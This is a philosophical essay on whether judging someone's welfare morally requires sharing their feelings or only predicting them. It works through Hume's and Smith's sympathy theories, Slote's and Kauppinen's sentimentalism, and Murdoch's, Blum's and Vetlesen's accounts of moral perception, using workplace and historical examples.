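# Must one feel with others to judge what is good or bad for them? Shared feeling and prediction in moral judgement

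## The question and the terms it needs

People often judge an act wrong because they see that it hurts someone. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such a judgement requires. In one tradition, which goes back to David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century, it depends on feeling some of the other person's pain. Opponents of this view think an accurate estimate of how the other person is doing is enough, even if the judge feels no distress. The evidence comes from experiments on pain, people with unusual empathy and, more recently, artificial systems that infer feelings.

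Suppose Ruth's father died two weeks ago. She is back at work, and when people ask how she is, she says "I'm fine." Someone on her team must write a long report. Paul looks across at her and feels a pang. Joan feels no pang, but she remembers that Ruth was close to her father. She also knows that grief rarely lifts in two weeks and that people at work say "I'm fine" whether they are or not, so she infers that Ruth is probably suffering. Both conclude that it would be wrong to assign Ruth the report.

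To reach their judgement, Paul and Joan each had to notice that Ruth is badly off, although she denies it, and form some idea of how badly. They then judged it wrong to give her the work. They may or may not now be moved to do something, such as write the report themselves. Writers on empathy often treat these four steps as one, yet a person can manage one and fail at the next. Someone might see that Ruth is unhappy but badly misjudge how unhappy she is, or be right about both and see nothing wrong in giving her the work, or think it wrong and give it to her anyway.

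### Feeling with, feeling for, and working out

Paul's pang looks like affective sharing, which means coming to feel something like what another person feels, because that person feels it, while knowing that the feeling began with them. In *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), the neuroscientist Tania Singer repeats a definition of "empathy" that she and Frédérique de Vignemont proposed. It has four conditions. Paul must be in an affective state, the state must resemble Ruth's, observing or imagining her state must have caused it, and he must know that she is its source.

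Emotional contagion is catching a feeling from someone else without knowing that they are its source. For example, Paul catches Ruth's low mood in a meeting but blames the weather. Panic spreads through a crowd in this way, and newborns who cry when they hear another newborn cry are probably another example.

If Ruth is numb, or relieved that a long illness is over, Paul is feeling what he would feel in her place, and it is less clear whether his pang counts as empathy. The psychologist Daniel Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, separates imagining how another person feels from imagining how one would feel in her situation. He allows that the second can help when one knows little about the other person, but warns that people become absorbed in their own reactions and stop paying attention to her. Paul cannot tell from the pang alone which of the two he has done. The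 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* contrasts writers who require closely similar feelings for empathy with the psychologist Martin Hoffman, who requires only that the feeling fit the other's situation better than one's own.

Joan has cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, with or without feeling it oneself. It draws on theory of mind, the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Joan takes the predictive route, which means she infers these states from evidence and general knowledge without sharing the feeling. Some authors would hesitate to call this "empathy". Antti Kauppinen's *Empathy and Moral Judgment* (2016) reserves "cognitive empathy" for imaginatively taking another's perspective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the term may mislead,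 since "empathy" implies knowing from the inside how someone feels, whereas Joan only infers it. Paul may also have cognitive empathy, since he could feel the pang and still reason as Joan does.

Concern is caring that another person fares well, for her own sake, and it need not match what she feels. Someone can worry about Ruth without being concerned for her. Elodie Malbois's *What is Sympathy?* (2022) explains why by distinguishing an emotion's object, which is what it is about, from its focus, which is the person or thing whose importance to us makes sense of the emotion. A manager might fear that Ruth will break down. If his reason is that the report would be late, his fear is about Ruth but its focus is the report. If his reason is what the breakdown would do to her, the focus is Ruth, and his fear is concern.

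Batson and the primatologist Frans de Waal disagreed in a published exchange about whether concern has to grow out of affective sharing. De Waal held that the other's situation becomes partly our own and that empathy is almost always self-oriented and other-oriented at once. As Batson reads de Waal's model, automatic resonance is at the core and concern forms a layer over it. Batson answered with the example of an unconscious accident victim, for whom we feel concern even though the victim feels nothing for us to share. The example shows that concern can occur without a matching feeling at that moment, but it doesn't settle whether someone who had never shared a feeling could come to be concerned about anyone. The disagreement is also partly about the definition of empathy, because sorrow for the accident victim might count as empathy on Hoffman's looser definition.

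Batson holds that we feel concern for someone when we see that she is in need and value her welfare, and he denies that this depends on seeing ourselves in her. In a 2005 experiment, he and his colleagues had undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a fellow student, a three-year-old child, a dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most like themselves but reported the least concern for her, 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. These are self-reports, and they test similarity, not affective sharing, but they count against the idea that we feel for others only to the extent that they resemble us.

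This leaves open whether Joan cares about Ruth. She may value Ruth's welfare steadily without feeling any tenderness that morning. Or she may not care, like a negotiator who works out what an opponent feels in order to beat him.

Personal distress is one's own discomfort at another person's suffering. Paul feels it if he finds Ruth's grief so hard to be near that he starts eating lunch in another room. Singer describes this distress as affective sharing so intense that the line between self and other blurs. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* defines it more broadly, so that the distress need not resemble what the other person feels. Under both definitions, the distress is about oneself, and leaving can relieve it as effectively as helping.

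In life, these states occur together. The Stanford entry describes the funeral of a friend's child, where a mourner catches the sadness around her, imagines what the family feels, is sorry for them, and worries about what she should be doing elsewhere. A study that records only that she was upset cannot distinguish these states.

### The trouble with "empathy" and "sympathy"

Authors attach these two words to different items on the list. Singer uses "compassion" for what Batson calls "empathic concern". Stephen Darwall, Nancy Eisenberg and Heidi Maibom, whose definitions Malbois compares, call it "sympathy". *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) uses "motivational empathy" for something very close to it. Singer uses "empathy" for affective sharing, while *Empathy* (Zaki et al., 2016) uses it for both sharing and understanding. Singer also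 separates contagion from empathy, while *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* (2025) treats contagion as a component of empathy.

The word "sympathy" can mislead in older texts. Hume and Smith used it in a sense closer to today's "empathy" than to today's "sympathy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* points out that their term covered the passing of feelings from one person to another, including contagion. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English only in 1909, to translate the German *Einfühlung*.

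Batson, in *These Things Called Empathy*, lists eight phenomena called empathy and argues that they are separate psychological states, not parts of a single thing. *Friends or Foes*, a review of research on empathy and morality, suggests that researchers might do best to abandon the "muddy concept". If one psychologist measures affective sharing and another measures concern, the first can report that empathy distorts moral judgement, the second can report that it improves it, and both can be right.

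### Feeling badly and faring badly

Paul and Joan have both focused on how Ruth feels. Whether giving her the report would be wrong may depend instead on her welfare, which is how well her life or situation is going for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three groups.

Hedonists say welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, and she would believe they were real. Many people think plugging in for life would be a mistake, although nothing would be missing from her experience. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is a useful habit of mind, since people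 who value real activities for their own sake end up with more pleasure.

Desire theories avoid the objection from the machine, because the woman on it wanted to write a novel and has not written one. But not every satisfied desire seems to make a life better. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy without giving anything up. If a theory simply adds up satisfied desires, it implies that becoming addicted would make a person's life better. Desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have if fully informed. But John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who is informed about all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. This example is awkward for desire theorists, though some accept that counting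 grass is the best life for her.

According to objective list theories, some goods, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. Critics find it high-handed to tell someone that a thing she neither wants nor enjoys is good for her. On a hybrid view that accepts this objection, such goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them.

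On all three theories, a person can feel good even though their life is going badly. Hoffman's example is a child who plays happily, unaware that doctors have diagnosed a serious illness. A hedonist will point to the pain ahead and the pleasures the child may lose, a desire theorist to hopes that may not be fulfilled, and an objective list theorist to friendships and achievements that may never happen. An observer who shared only the child's present feeling would be cheerful. Most adults would instead feel sad, because they would know about the illness.

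The report might instead give structure to Ruth's week, so that she would be better off with it even if she felt no better for months. Feelings are all that Paul and Joan need to know about only if hedonism is true, and even a hedonist would consider the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings over time, of which this morning's mood is a small sample.

### Four claims about empathy and moral judgement

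Few people dispute that empathy sometimes affects moral judgement. Kauppinen opens his chapter with the photograph of a drowned Syrian boy on a Turkish beach in September 2015. The photograph led many people to condemn European refugee policy, although they had known for some time that large numbers of refugees were risking their lives. He then distinguishes four stronger claims.

The first claim is about causes. In its simplest form, it is that whenever someone makes a moral judgement about a situation that stirs feeling in another person, affective sharing with that person helps cause the judgement. Joan looks like a counterexample if she really did make a judgement and felt nothing.

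One can also claim that empathy constitutes moral judgement, so that Paul's disapproval consists in an empathic feeling, either with the person affected or with the agent. This differs from the causal claim because a judgement can outlast a feeling that caused it, but not a feeling it consists in. Suppose the feeling has gone by lunchtime and Paul still thinks it wrong to burden Ruth. This is consistent with the causal claim, but a defender of constitution has to find some other feeling in him or explain what his later opinion is.

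The explanatory claim, which is more indirect, is that empathic feelings are a necessary part of the best explanation of why people accept norms against harming others and why they hold them as moral norms. On the moral/conventional distinction, people judge moral violations wrong whatever an authority says, and conventional violations wrong only because a rule forbids them. Most people would think it wrong to overload a grieving colleague with work even if the manager allowed it, but few would think the same of using the wrong font. Joan is not a counterexample to the explanatory claim, because her norms may still have come from empathy. She may have shared the hurt of several overburdened people when she was young and drawn a general rule from it, which she now applies coolly. Or other people may have shared such feelings instead. Kauppinen describes a cultural version, in which norms that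 fit people's empathic tendencies prevail over other norms, and individuals then learn them without empathising.

The last claim is that empathy improves moral judgement by making it more likely to be correct. Kauppinen thinks this is almost trivially true of cognitive empathy in some cases. If Joan's verdict depends on whether Ruth is suffering, a good way of finding that out can only help. Whether affective sharing improves judgement is much disputed, because people share the feelings of those near them more readily than the feelings of strangers or of large numbers. Empathy could improve moral judgement even if the other three claims were false, much as spectacles improve reading without being part of what reading is.

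### What "the same judgement" could mean

A defender of the causal claim may reply that Joan says the same words as Paul but has not made the same judgement. How good this reply is depends on which sense of "same judgement" is meant.

Paul and Joan reach the same verdict, but perhaps for different reasons. If asked why Ruth should not be given the report, one might say that she is exhausted and it would make things worse, while the other might say that the staff handbook sets aside a month after a death in the family. Kauppinen mentions studies in which some people with unusual empathy call the same acts wrong as other people do, but rarely give the victim's suffering as the reason.

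They may also judge new cases differently. Another colleague has lost a father he had not spoken to for twenty years, another has lost her dog, and Ruth herself asks for the report because she cannot bear to sit idle. The handbook does not cover all of these. Kauppinen suggests that people who lack empathy will go wrong mainly where the rules they have learned give no answer or conflicting ones, though in 2016 he knew of no experiment that had tested this.

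Readiness to act is a separate test. Psychopaths care little or nothing about how others feel, and Kauppinen reports that they generally class the same actions as wrong as other people do, yet seem unmoved by the wrongness. Some philosophers conclude that they are only repeating what they have been taught. That conclusion relies on internalism, the disputed view that a genuine moral judgement brings some motivation with it. Paul does not automatically do better on this test, since he may be hiding in the other lunch room while Joan writes the report.

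The answer therefore depends largely on how we define "judgement". If judgement by definition includes readiness to act, then Joan, who is unmoved, has not judged at all, and no experiment that records only verdicts could show otherwise. If judgement is only the verdict, a new employee who has memorised the handbook judges as well as anyone in the office, at least until Ruth asks for the report.

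## Sympathy as the source of moral judgement in Hume, Smith and their successors

David Hume and Adam Smith both traced moral judgement to people's capacity to share one another's feelings. They disagreed about how people do this, but both allowed that someone can judge well while feeling very little. The case of Joan, who worked out that Ruth was suffering but felt no distress herself, is therefore less of a problem for their theories than it first appears.

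### How a passion passes from one person to another

Hume called the process "sympathy" and explained it in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). His explanation relies on distinguishing impressions, which include sensations and emotions, from ideas, which are their fainter copies. Grief is an impression, and the thought of grief is an idea. In *Of the love of fame*, Hume claims that the two differ only in the force with which they strike the mind, so a lively enough thought of grief would be grief. He mentions that people can make themselves ill by often thinking of an illness.

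Suppose Paul sees signs of grief in Ruth's expression. They give him an idea of grief, but at this point he only believes that she is grieving, much as he might believe that it is raining. Hume thinks everyone always has a very lively impression of themselves, and that its liveliness spreads to whatever they relate to themselves. Ruth is sitting near Paul, and she resembles him because any passion in one human being has some parallel in every other. She resembles him more closely if they share a language or a temperament. Kinship and acquaintance also count as relations. The more such relations there are, the livelier his idea of her grief becomes, until it turns into grief.

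Hume cites as evidence men of good family who have lost their money and go to live among strangers. Contempt hurts them more at home because it comes from people who are both relatives and neighbours, so kinship and nearness combine. After they move, their relatives are far away and their neighbours are unrelated to them, so contempt from either group hurts less. This fits the theory, but Hume adds that such men hide their birth from their new neighbours. People who don't know that a man has come down in the world cannot despise him for it, which would explain much of his relief without any transfer of liveliness.

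Paul has to work out that Ruth is grieving before he can grieve with her, and up to that point he and Joan do the same thing. Hume writes in *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices* that "No passion of another discovers itself immediately to the mind". We infer the passion from its effects, such as a tone of voice, or from its causes. Hume says that if he were present at a terrible operation, the heating of the irons would fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon had begun. He uses sympathy to explain how a belief about someone else's feelings comes to affect us, and he assumes that we can form that belief.

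Hume also uses sympathy to explain moral approval, which he considers a particular kind of pleasure that we feel when we consider someone's character without thinking of our own interests. We can feel it, for example, towards a stranger whose skill in business has got him out of serious difficulties. The skill does us no good, so it can please us only because it benefits him, and his benefit can please us only through sympathy. Similarly, we approve of kindness because we sympathise with the people it helps. Strictly, we approve of the character, and an action matters only as a sign of it.

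Justice needs a longer explanation, because a single just act can do harm. Hume's example is a judge who takes money from a poor man and gives it to a rich one, as the law requires. If we sympathised only with the two men in court, we would often want the judge to break the law. Hume answers that the whole system of law benefits everyone, and that we approve of it through sympathy with society.

All this assumes that approval has to be a feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* gives Hume's main argument for this, which is that moral distinctions can influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone. For Hume, reason still has to establish the facts, but a being without feelings could not tell virtue from vice. The first premise is a form of internalism, so anyone who thinks a person could judge an act wrong and have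 no motive at all to avoid it will reject that premise.

### Distance, and virtue in rags

Hume raised two objections to his own theory. One is that we sympathise more with friends than with strangers, and more with people nearby than with people far away, yet we approve equally of the same qualities "in China as in England". Our esteem therefore seems to come from something other than sympathy.

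Hume answers that judging from our own position would be unworkable. People in different positions would contradict each other, and each of us would contradict himself whenever his position changed, as when a stranger becomes a friend. We therefore adopt what he calls "some common point of view". We set aside how a person affects us and our friends, and sympathise with the person himself and those who have dealings with him. If Ruth's manager is harsh, his golf partner and a reader in another country can both consider what it is like to work for him, and so they can agree.

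Hume compares this with judging beauty. A beautiful face gives us less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we do not call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look if we approached. Similarly, a diligent servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, yet we do not call the servant more praiseworthy, because we know that Brutus would move us more if we were equally near to him.

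This explains why people who feel differently can agree, but it raises a problem for the simplest form of the theory. Hume admits that our feelings are sometimes too "stubborn" to correct, and that we then correct only our language. Someone may then call Brutus the better man while loving the servant more, so the strength of the sympathy he is feeling does not produce that verdict.

The other objection concerns virtuous people who cannot help anyone. "Virtue in rags is still virtue," Hume writes, and we esteem a generous man even if he is in a dungeon. But if we approve of generosity because we share the pleasure of those who benefit, we should not approve of the prisoner's generosity, since no one benefits from it. Hume replies that the imagination passes easily from a cause to its usual effect, even when the effect does not occur. A well-designed house pleases us even if we know that no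 one will ever live in it. We do feel more when generosity succeeds, but we correct for luck in our judgements, as we do for distance.

The reply is plausible, but it means that approval does not always involve shared feeling. The spectator takes pleasure in happiness that the prisoner would cause if he were free, and nobody is feeling that happiness. Hume in the operating room is likewise terrified by pain that has not started.

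Hume also separates judging from being moved to act. He says that a house may displease me because it is inconvenient for its owner, yet I may still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. Feelings must "touch the heart" to control what we do, but they can shape our approval without going beyond the imagination. This is consistent with his argument that moral distinctions influence action, because that argument requires only that they can move us, and other motives may be stronger.

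When Hume rewrote his moral philosophy in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he left out the mechanism that turns ideas into impressions. In the section *Why Utility pleases*, he starts from the observation that people praise the social virtues for their usefulness. He now explains why usefulness to others pleases us by appealing to "humanity", a general fellow-feeling that he treats as a basic fact about people. Humanity is closer to concern than to affective sharing. Joan could have it without feeling any grief, provided that she would rather Ruth were well than miserable. Someone entirely indifferent would have no such preference, however well she reasoned. The later theory therefore requires less than the *Treatise* did, but it still requires some feeling.

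### Smith and the change of places

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith starts from the premise that we cannot perceive another person's feelings through our senses. If my brother is on the rack and I am comfortable, I can form an idea of his pain only by imagining what I would feel in his place. My imagination copies my own sensations, not his. I then feel something like his pain, though more weakly, and the feeling grows stronger as I imagine his situation more vividly.

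In Hume's account, Paul starts from the signs of Ruth's grief, while in Smith's he starts mainly from her situation. Smith allows that a smile or a sorrowful face can affect us immediately, but says that such sympathy is slight until we know the cause of the feeling. When we hear someone wailing, we ask, "What has befallen you?" When we see an angry man and do not know what provoked him, we tend to side with the people he is shouting at, because we can see the danger they are in. If Hume's mechanism worked alone, we would catch the man's anger instead, since he shows it so plainly.

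Smith also describes cases where we feel something for people that they do not feel themselves. We blush for a rude man who has no idea that he is being rude. We pity someone who has lost his reason, although he "laughs and sings perhaps" and is unaware that anything is wrong. He feels no distress, so ours cannot be a copy of his. Smith says that our distress comes from imagining what we would feel if we were reduced to his condition and could still look at it with our present reason, which he admits may be impossible.

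We even sympathise with the dead. We think how miserable it must be to lose the sunlight, lie in a cold grave and be forgotten, because we imagine our own living minds inside their bodies. Smith thinks that none of this can trouble the dead and calls it an "illusion of the imagination". He thinks a mother listening to her sick baby makes a similar mistake. Her idea of its suffering includes her own fears about how the illness will end, but the baby feels only its present discomfort.

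None of these spectators meets the definition of affective sharing, because they respond to the other person's situation. Their response may be a better or a worse guide to that person's welfare than a copied feeling would be. The man who has lost his reason, like Hoffman's playing child, is faring worse than he feels, so a visitor who caught his good mood would be misled. But by Smith's own account, we learn nothing true about how the dead are faring by imagining ourselves in a grave. Spectators who imagine changing places bring their own memory, foresight and fears into the other person's situation, and whether these belong there varies from case to case.

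The other person's actual feelings matter at the next step, when the spectator judges those feelings. Paul has imagined Ruth's situation and felt some grief, and he now compares his own grief with the grief she shows. He finds her grief appropriate if the two match, but would think it excessive if she showed far more than he can enter into. Smith says that approving of someone's feelings is the same thing as noticing that we fully sympathise with them, just as approving of someone's opinion is the same thing as sharing it.

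The match is never exact, because Paul always knows that he is only imagining. Smith thinks that sufferers sense this and lower their feelings to a level others can follow, more with acquaintances than with friends and most of all with strangers. This would explain why Ruth says "I'm fine" at work. She would not be simply pretending, though, because Smith thinks that being among people who share our feelings less actually calms us.

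To decide whether someone has done wrong, the spectator has to change places with more than one person. According to Kauppinen's summary of Smith, roughly, we disapprove of an agent if we imagine being both the agent and those affected, and find that we would resent the ill will shown by the action. Suppose Ruth resents her manager for giving her the report, but he had been abroad and knew nothing of her father's death. Paul imagines being the manager and finds no ill will. Smith holds that we do not sympathise with resentment against a person unless we disapprove of his motives, so Paul will understand that Ruth is upset but will not blame anyone.

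### The impartial spectator

Changing places does not by itself remove bias. If Paul likes Ruth and dislikes the manager, he will imagine her side more fully than the manager's. Smith therefore tests feelings by what an impartial spectator would feel. Kauppinen describes this spectator as any normal person who favours nobody involved and does not think himself more important than others. An insult to a stranger angers such a person as much as the same insult to a friend. When we take up this position, we assume that any decent person who did not take sides would feel as we do, and Kauppinen thinks this assumption makes the feeling a moral one.

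Smith's impartial spectator has ordinary emotions but no partiality. Smith admires people who resent an injury only as far as this spectator would be indignant on their behalf. The economist John Harsanyi's impartial observer, by contrast, compares outcomes by their utility. We can also view our own situation as Smith's spectator would. A man who has lost his job may realise how his situation looks to people it does not affect, and begin to see it in what Smith calls a "candid and impartial light".

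Hume and Smith both remove the judge's personal bias, but Kauppinen argues that they arrive at different moral rules. Hume's spectator sympathises with everybody affected, and so tends to approve of whatever rules serve the general good. Because Smith's spectator puts himself in the place of each person, he can sympathise with the resentment of a person sacrificed for the benefit of many. Suppose an office always gives the worst work to whoever is least likely to complain, and everyone else is happier for it. Hume's spectator has to ask whether the general benefits outweigh the harm, while Smith's may object on behalf of that worker however happy the others are.

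### Slote's "empathy with empathy"

Michael Slote's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2010) takes up the sentimentalist tradition but explains approval differently. As Kauppinen reports, Slote thinks that we approve of an agent by empathising with the agent's own empathy. Suppose Paul writes the report out of tenderness for Ruth, so that she does not have to. A colleague who notices this catches some of his warmth and feels warmly towards him, and this feeling is her approval. If Paul had treated Ruth with indifference, the colleague would have been chilled by it, and that chill would have been her disapproval. Because approval and disapproval are feelings on this account, Slote can explain why people tend to act on their moral judgements.

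The main difficulty is that Paul's warmth is for Ruth, so if the colleague catches it, she should feel warmly towards Ruth and not towards Paul. Slote replies that a feeling caught from someone is about whatever caused it, which here is Paul's feeling. Kauppinen answers with a case of anger. If you are angry with Eilis and I empathise with you, your anger has caused mine, so Slote's view implies that I am now angry with you, which is plainly false.

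Slote could say instead that the colleague notices Paul's warmth and responds with warmth of her own. This would put the feeling in the right place, but she would then be reacting to Paul's feeling, as people react to kindness with gratitude, rather than sharing it. That would bring the theory somewhat closer to Smith's.

A chill is also not much like blame. Indignation is hot and makes people want to hold someone to account, whereas a chill may only make them want to leave. An agent's empathy doesn't guarantee approval either. In an example that Kauppinen adapts from the philosopher Justin D'Arms, an animal rights activist throws a cake in a politician's face out of empathy for farm animals. We can disapprove of this without supposing that the activist lacked empathy.

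Slote also gives up the correction for distance. He holds that our moral obligations are partial in the same way as our empathy, so we owe more to those we empathise with more easily. This makes Hume's common point of view unnecessary for settling what we owe others. It also makes it harder to criticise someone whose empathy reaches only people like himself.

### Kauppinen's regulated empathy

Kauppinen keeps the correction but describes it as emotion regulation, the deliberate strengthening or weakening of a feeling. To judge fairly between a friend and a stranger, we have to feel more for the stranger than comes naturally, and less for the friend. He does not think people do this every time they judge. It takes effort, and we can call an act wrong without it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that people condemn some acts that have no identifiable victim to feel for.

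Regulated empathy has a better chance of explaining where moral norms come from. The philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that norms against harm spread because noticing another's suffering triggers distress and concern, which make such norms easy to accept. Kauppinen objects that people's norms are more complicated than "do not cause suffering", because they distinguish intended from accidental harm, and harm as a means from harm as a side effect. The victim's suffering may be the same in each case, so a reaction to suffering alone would not produce them. Someone who takes the agent's perspective as well as the victim's has a reason to draw these distinctions.

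This argument rests on explanatory power, and there are rival explanations. Some psychologists think people inherit a moral "grammar" or a disposition to disapprove of behaviour that harms their group. Prinz thinks parents condition their children to disapprove of certain acts. Kauppinen replies that conditioning does not explain why parents pass on these norms and not others, and that his own account does not need an innate moral faculty. His account also predicts that a vivid encounter with suffering can make people revise a principle they already hold, as may have happened with slavery. But he acknowledges that settling the matter would take a detailed comparison with the alternatives.

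Kauppinen concludes that empathy does not cause or constitute every moral judgement, and that people may be able to tell moral norms from other norms without it. But he thinks that people who cannot put themselves in others' places and feel for them have trouble grasping why an act is wrong, which he calls moral insight. His example is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps and may sincerely have believed that morality required him to obey his superiors. Kauppinen argues that Eichmann would have been less enthusiastic about his orders if he had imagined himself in the position of the people they affected.

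The Eichmann example supports the view that imagining other people's situations plays a role in moral judgement, but it cannot show how much sharing their feelings contributes. Eichmann might have changed his mind because he felt some of his victims' terror, or because he asked what the rules were for and whom they served. Kauppinen's conclusion is about perspective-taking and feeling together. Joan does take other people's perspectives, so it does not follow that she lacks insight.

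### How much of the correction is inference

Hume and Smith both start with feelings that vary from one judge to another and end with verdicts that vary much less, and much of the process looks like inference. Hume says we blame a crime in a history book as severely as one in our own neighbourhood because "we know from reflection" that the old crime would arouse equally strong feelings if it were as close. On this account, we judge the old crime by predicting what we would feel. Hume concedes that our passions do not always follow these corrections for distance, but says that only the corrected view counts when we pronounce on virtue and vice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rachel Cohon reads Hume as holding that moral distinctions are beliefs about which traits please or pain human spectators, and such beliefs can be true or false.

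Smith gives an example much like Joan's case. A stranger passes us in the street, visibly distressed, and someone tells us that his father has just died. We approve of his grief, but we may feel hardly anything, perhaps because we are busy or don't know him. Smith denies that this shows any lack of humanity. We have learned from experience how much sorrow such a loss causes, and we know that if we stopped to imagine it fully, we would sympathise. He calls this "conditional sympathy" and says our approval rests on our awareness of it.

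Elsewhere, Smith says that we use reason to form general moral rules by induction from many particular cases. We base most of our moral judgements on these rules, because immediate feeling changes too much with our health and mood. If people usually judge this way, Joan's way of judging is the normal one, and only some people sometimes feel a pang like Paul's.

Other passages make feeling more fundamental. Hume insists that approval "proceeds entirely from a moral taste". He thinks that what people call reason, when it opposes their passions, is only a calmer passion based on a more distant view. Smith says that even when we approve without feeling anything, our approval is "ultimately founded" on sympathy. We draw our general rules from cases in which something pleased or displeased our moral faculties, and without those reactions we would have nothing to generalise from. On this reading,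 we use inference to extend and correct what we have already learned through feeling.

The passages are compatible if Joan has grieved with people before. She can then predict what she would feel if she stopped to think about Ruth, and judge by that. The passages conflict over someone who has never shared a feeling with anyone, but who has watched other people closely and can say exactly what an impartial spectator would feel. Smith's conditional sympathy is not available to her, because she would not sympathise even if she took the time. Smith also writes that he judges another's resentment by his own and can have no other way of judging it. If Cohon is right about Hume, this person may do better by Hume's standards than by Smith's, since her beliefs about what pleases and pains human spectators would all be true.

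A judge who predicted other people's feelings without sharing them would be like a colour-blind person who uses an instrument to sort green cloth from red. He sorts every piece correctly, but the standard comes from people who can see the colours. We might say either that he knows which pieces are green or that he knows only which ones other people call green. Smith had little reason to consider such a judge, because he believed that even "the greatest ruffian" feels some sorrow at the sorrow of others. Some psychopaths may be exceptions.

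## Noticing that someone is badly off

The colour-blind man sorts only the cloth that someone hands him. Joan, similarly, can reach her verdict about the report once she has started to wonder how Ruth is, but nobody asked her to wonder. Ruth said she was fine, and Joan had her own work to think about. Several philosophers since the 1950s have argued that moral judgement begins before any verdict, when a person sees a situation as one in which somebody's welfare is at stake.

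### The passenger with the shopping bags

*Attentional Moral Perception* (Vance and Werner, 2022) quotes at length an example from Lawrence Blum's *Moral Perception and Particularity*. John is sitting on a subway train, and a woman is standing nearby with two fairly full shopping bags. John knows she is there but isn't paying her much attention, while another seated passenger is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. Blum thinks the two passengers differ morally even before either has decided anything, because only the second has perceived something that matters.

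Questioning John would not reveal this difference. If someone asked him whether the woman was uncomfortable, he would probably look up and say yes, and he might agree that he ought to offer her his seat. He has the knowledge and principles to answer the question, but it hasn't occurred to him to ask it.

Blum doesn't say how the other passenger noticed. She may have felt some of the strain in her own arms, or she may know what to look for after twenty years of carrying shopping home on that line. She also needs to be accurate. Vance and Werner point out that a person with good moral perception is less likely than others to see suffering where there is none.

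The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought moral philosophers of her time paid too much attention to choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she held that morality goes on continually between choices, since what we choose depends on what we have learned to see. In her best-known example, a woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, rude and "tiresomely juvenile", though she never lets it show. Later, M reflects and admits to herself that she is snobbish and jealous. She tries to look at D afresh, and gradually comes to see her as spontaneous and "delightfully youthful". Murdoch considers this change a moral achievement even though it makes no difference to how M treats D, who she imagines has by then moved away or died.

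M does not have to share any of D's feelings to do this. The obstacles were her own feelings. Murdoch thought that we fail to see other people mainly because of fantasy, our investment in false ideas of them, and she denied that wishing someone well guarantees that we understand her. Her remedy was patient attention, which she linked closely to love ("to love, that is, to see"). Love of this kind resembles concern more than affective sharing. It can also go wrong. Murdoch supposes that M's new picture of D is accurate but grants that it need not be. A mother-in-law who looked again out of guilt might replace an unfair picture with a flattering one.

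### Vetlesen on Eichmann

The philosopher Arne Johan Vetlesen argues in *Perception, Empathy, and Judgment* (1994) that moral action depends on judgement, and that judgement depends on perceiving that one faces a moral matter. He thinks perception and judgement each have a cognitive part and an emotional part, and that if either part fails, the whole fails. He calls the emotional part "empathy", a basic capacity to take an emotional interest in what a situation means for the people in it. This is broader than sharing their feelings and seems to include concern for them.

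Vetlesen develops the view in a disagreement with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who attended Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem in 1961. Arendt found Eichmann shallow, not monstrous, and concluded that he had failed to think, in particular about how things looked to people who were not present. Vetlesen objects that Arendt's account of judgement contains only intellectual capacities, so an intellectual failure was the only kind she could find. He thinks Eichmann was insensitive. Eichmann reportedly remained unmoved when survivors broke down in front of him as they testified, and Arendt scarcely discusses this. Kauppinen used Eichmann to show what happens when people apply rules without insight, but Vetlesen thinks the failure came earlier, and that Eichmann did not perceive the Jews as human beings because he had developed no empathy towards them.

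Vetlesen admits that he cannot prove this. Eichmann was on trial for his life in 1961 and had reasons to control his expression, so his calm is weak evidence of what he perceived twenty years earlier. Part of his testimony also points away from blindness. He told the court that he had stopped living by Kant's moral principles once he was given the task of carrying out the Final Solution, that he had known this, and that he had consoled himself by thinking he was no longer master of his own deeds. If he was telling the truth, he noticed a moral question and found a way to put it aside.

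It is also unclear whether the lack of feeling or the failure to see came first. Vetlesen describes how Nazi laws and offices turned people into cases, and how the division of labour let perpetrators kill without seeing or hearing anyone die. Arrangements like these would prevent feeling even in people capable of it. Eichmann may have had to stop thinking of his victims as figures in a table before he could feel anything for them.

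### Whether wrongness itself can be seen

Blum and Vetlesen both speak of "perception", though they may mean it only as a metaphor. Robert Audi takes it literally. A dog can see a stabbing without seeing that it is wrong. *Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) holds that people can see the wrongness too, though not as they see a colour. They see it by seeing the ordinary features that make the act wrong, much as a person greets someone by raising a hand. If I see a man slash a car's tyres, I can see that he is wronging someone only if I also know that the car is not his and understand something of what it means to destroy another person's property.

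The experience includes what Audi calls a felt sense that the act is wrong or does not fit the situation, integrated with what one sees. In one of his examples, a man deliberately spills hot tea on his wife's hand because she embarrassed him. In another, food is being distributed and a smaller family gets a larger box. We might feel revulsion at the first but only register that something is out of place in the second, and Audi says that the felt sense "may (but need not)" be emotional. So even if he is right that we perceive wrongness, it does not follow that we need emotion to do so.

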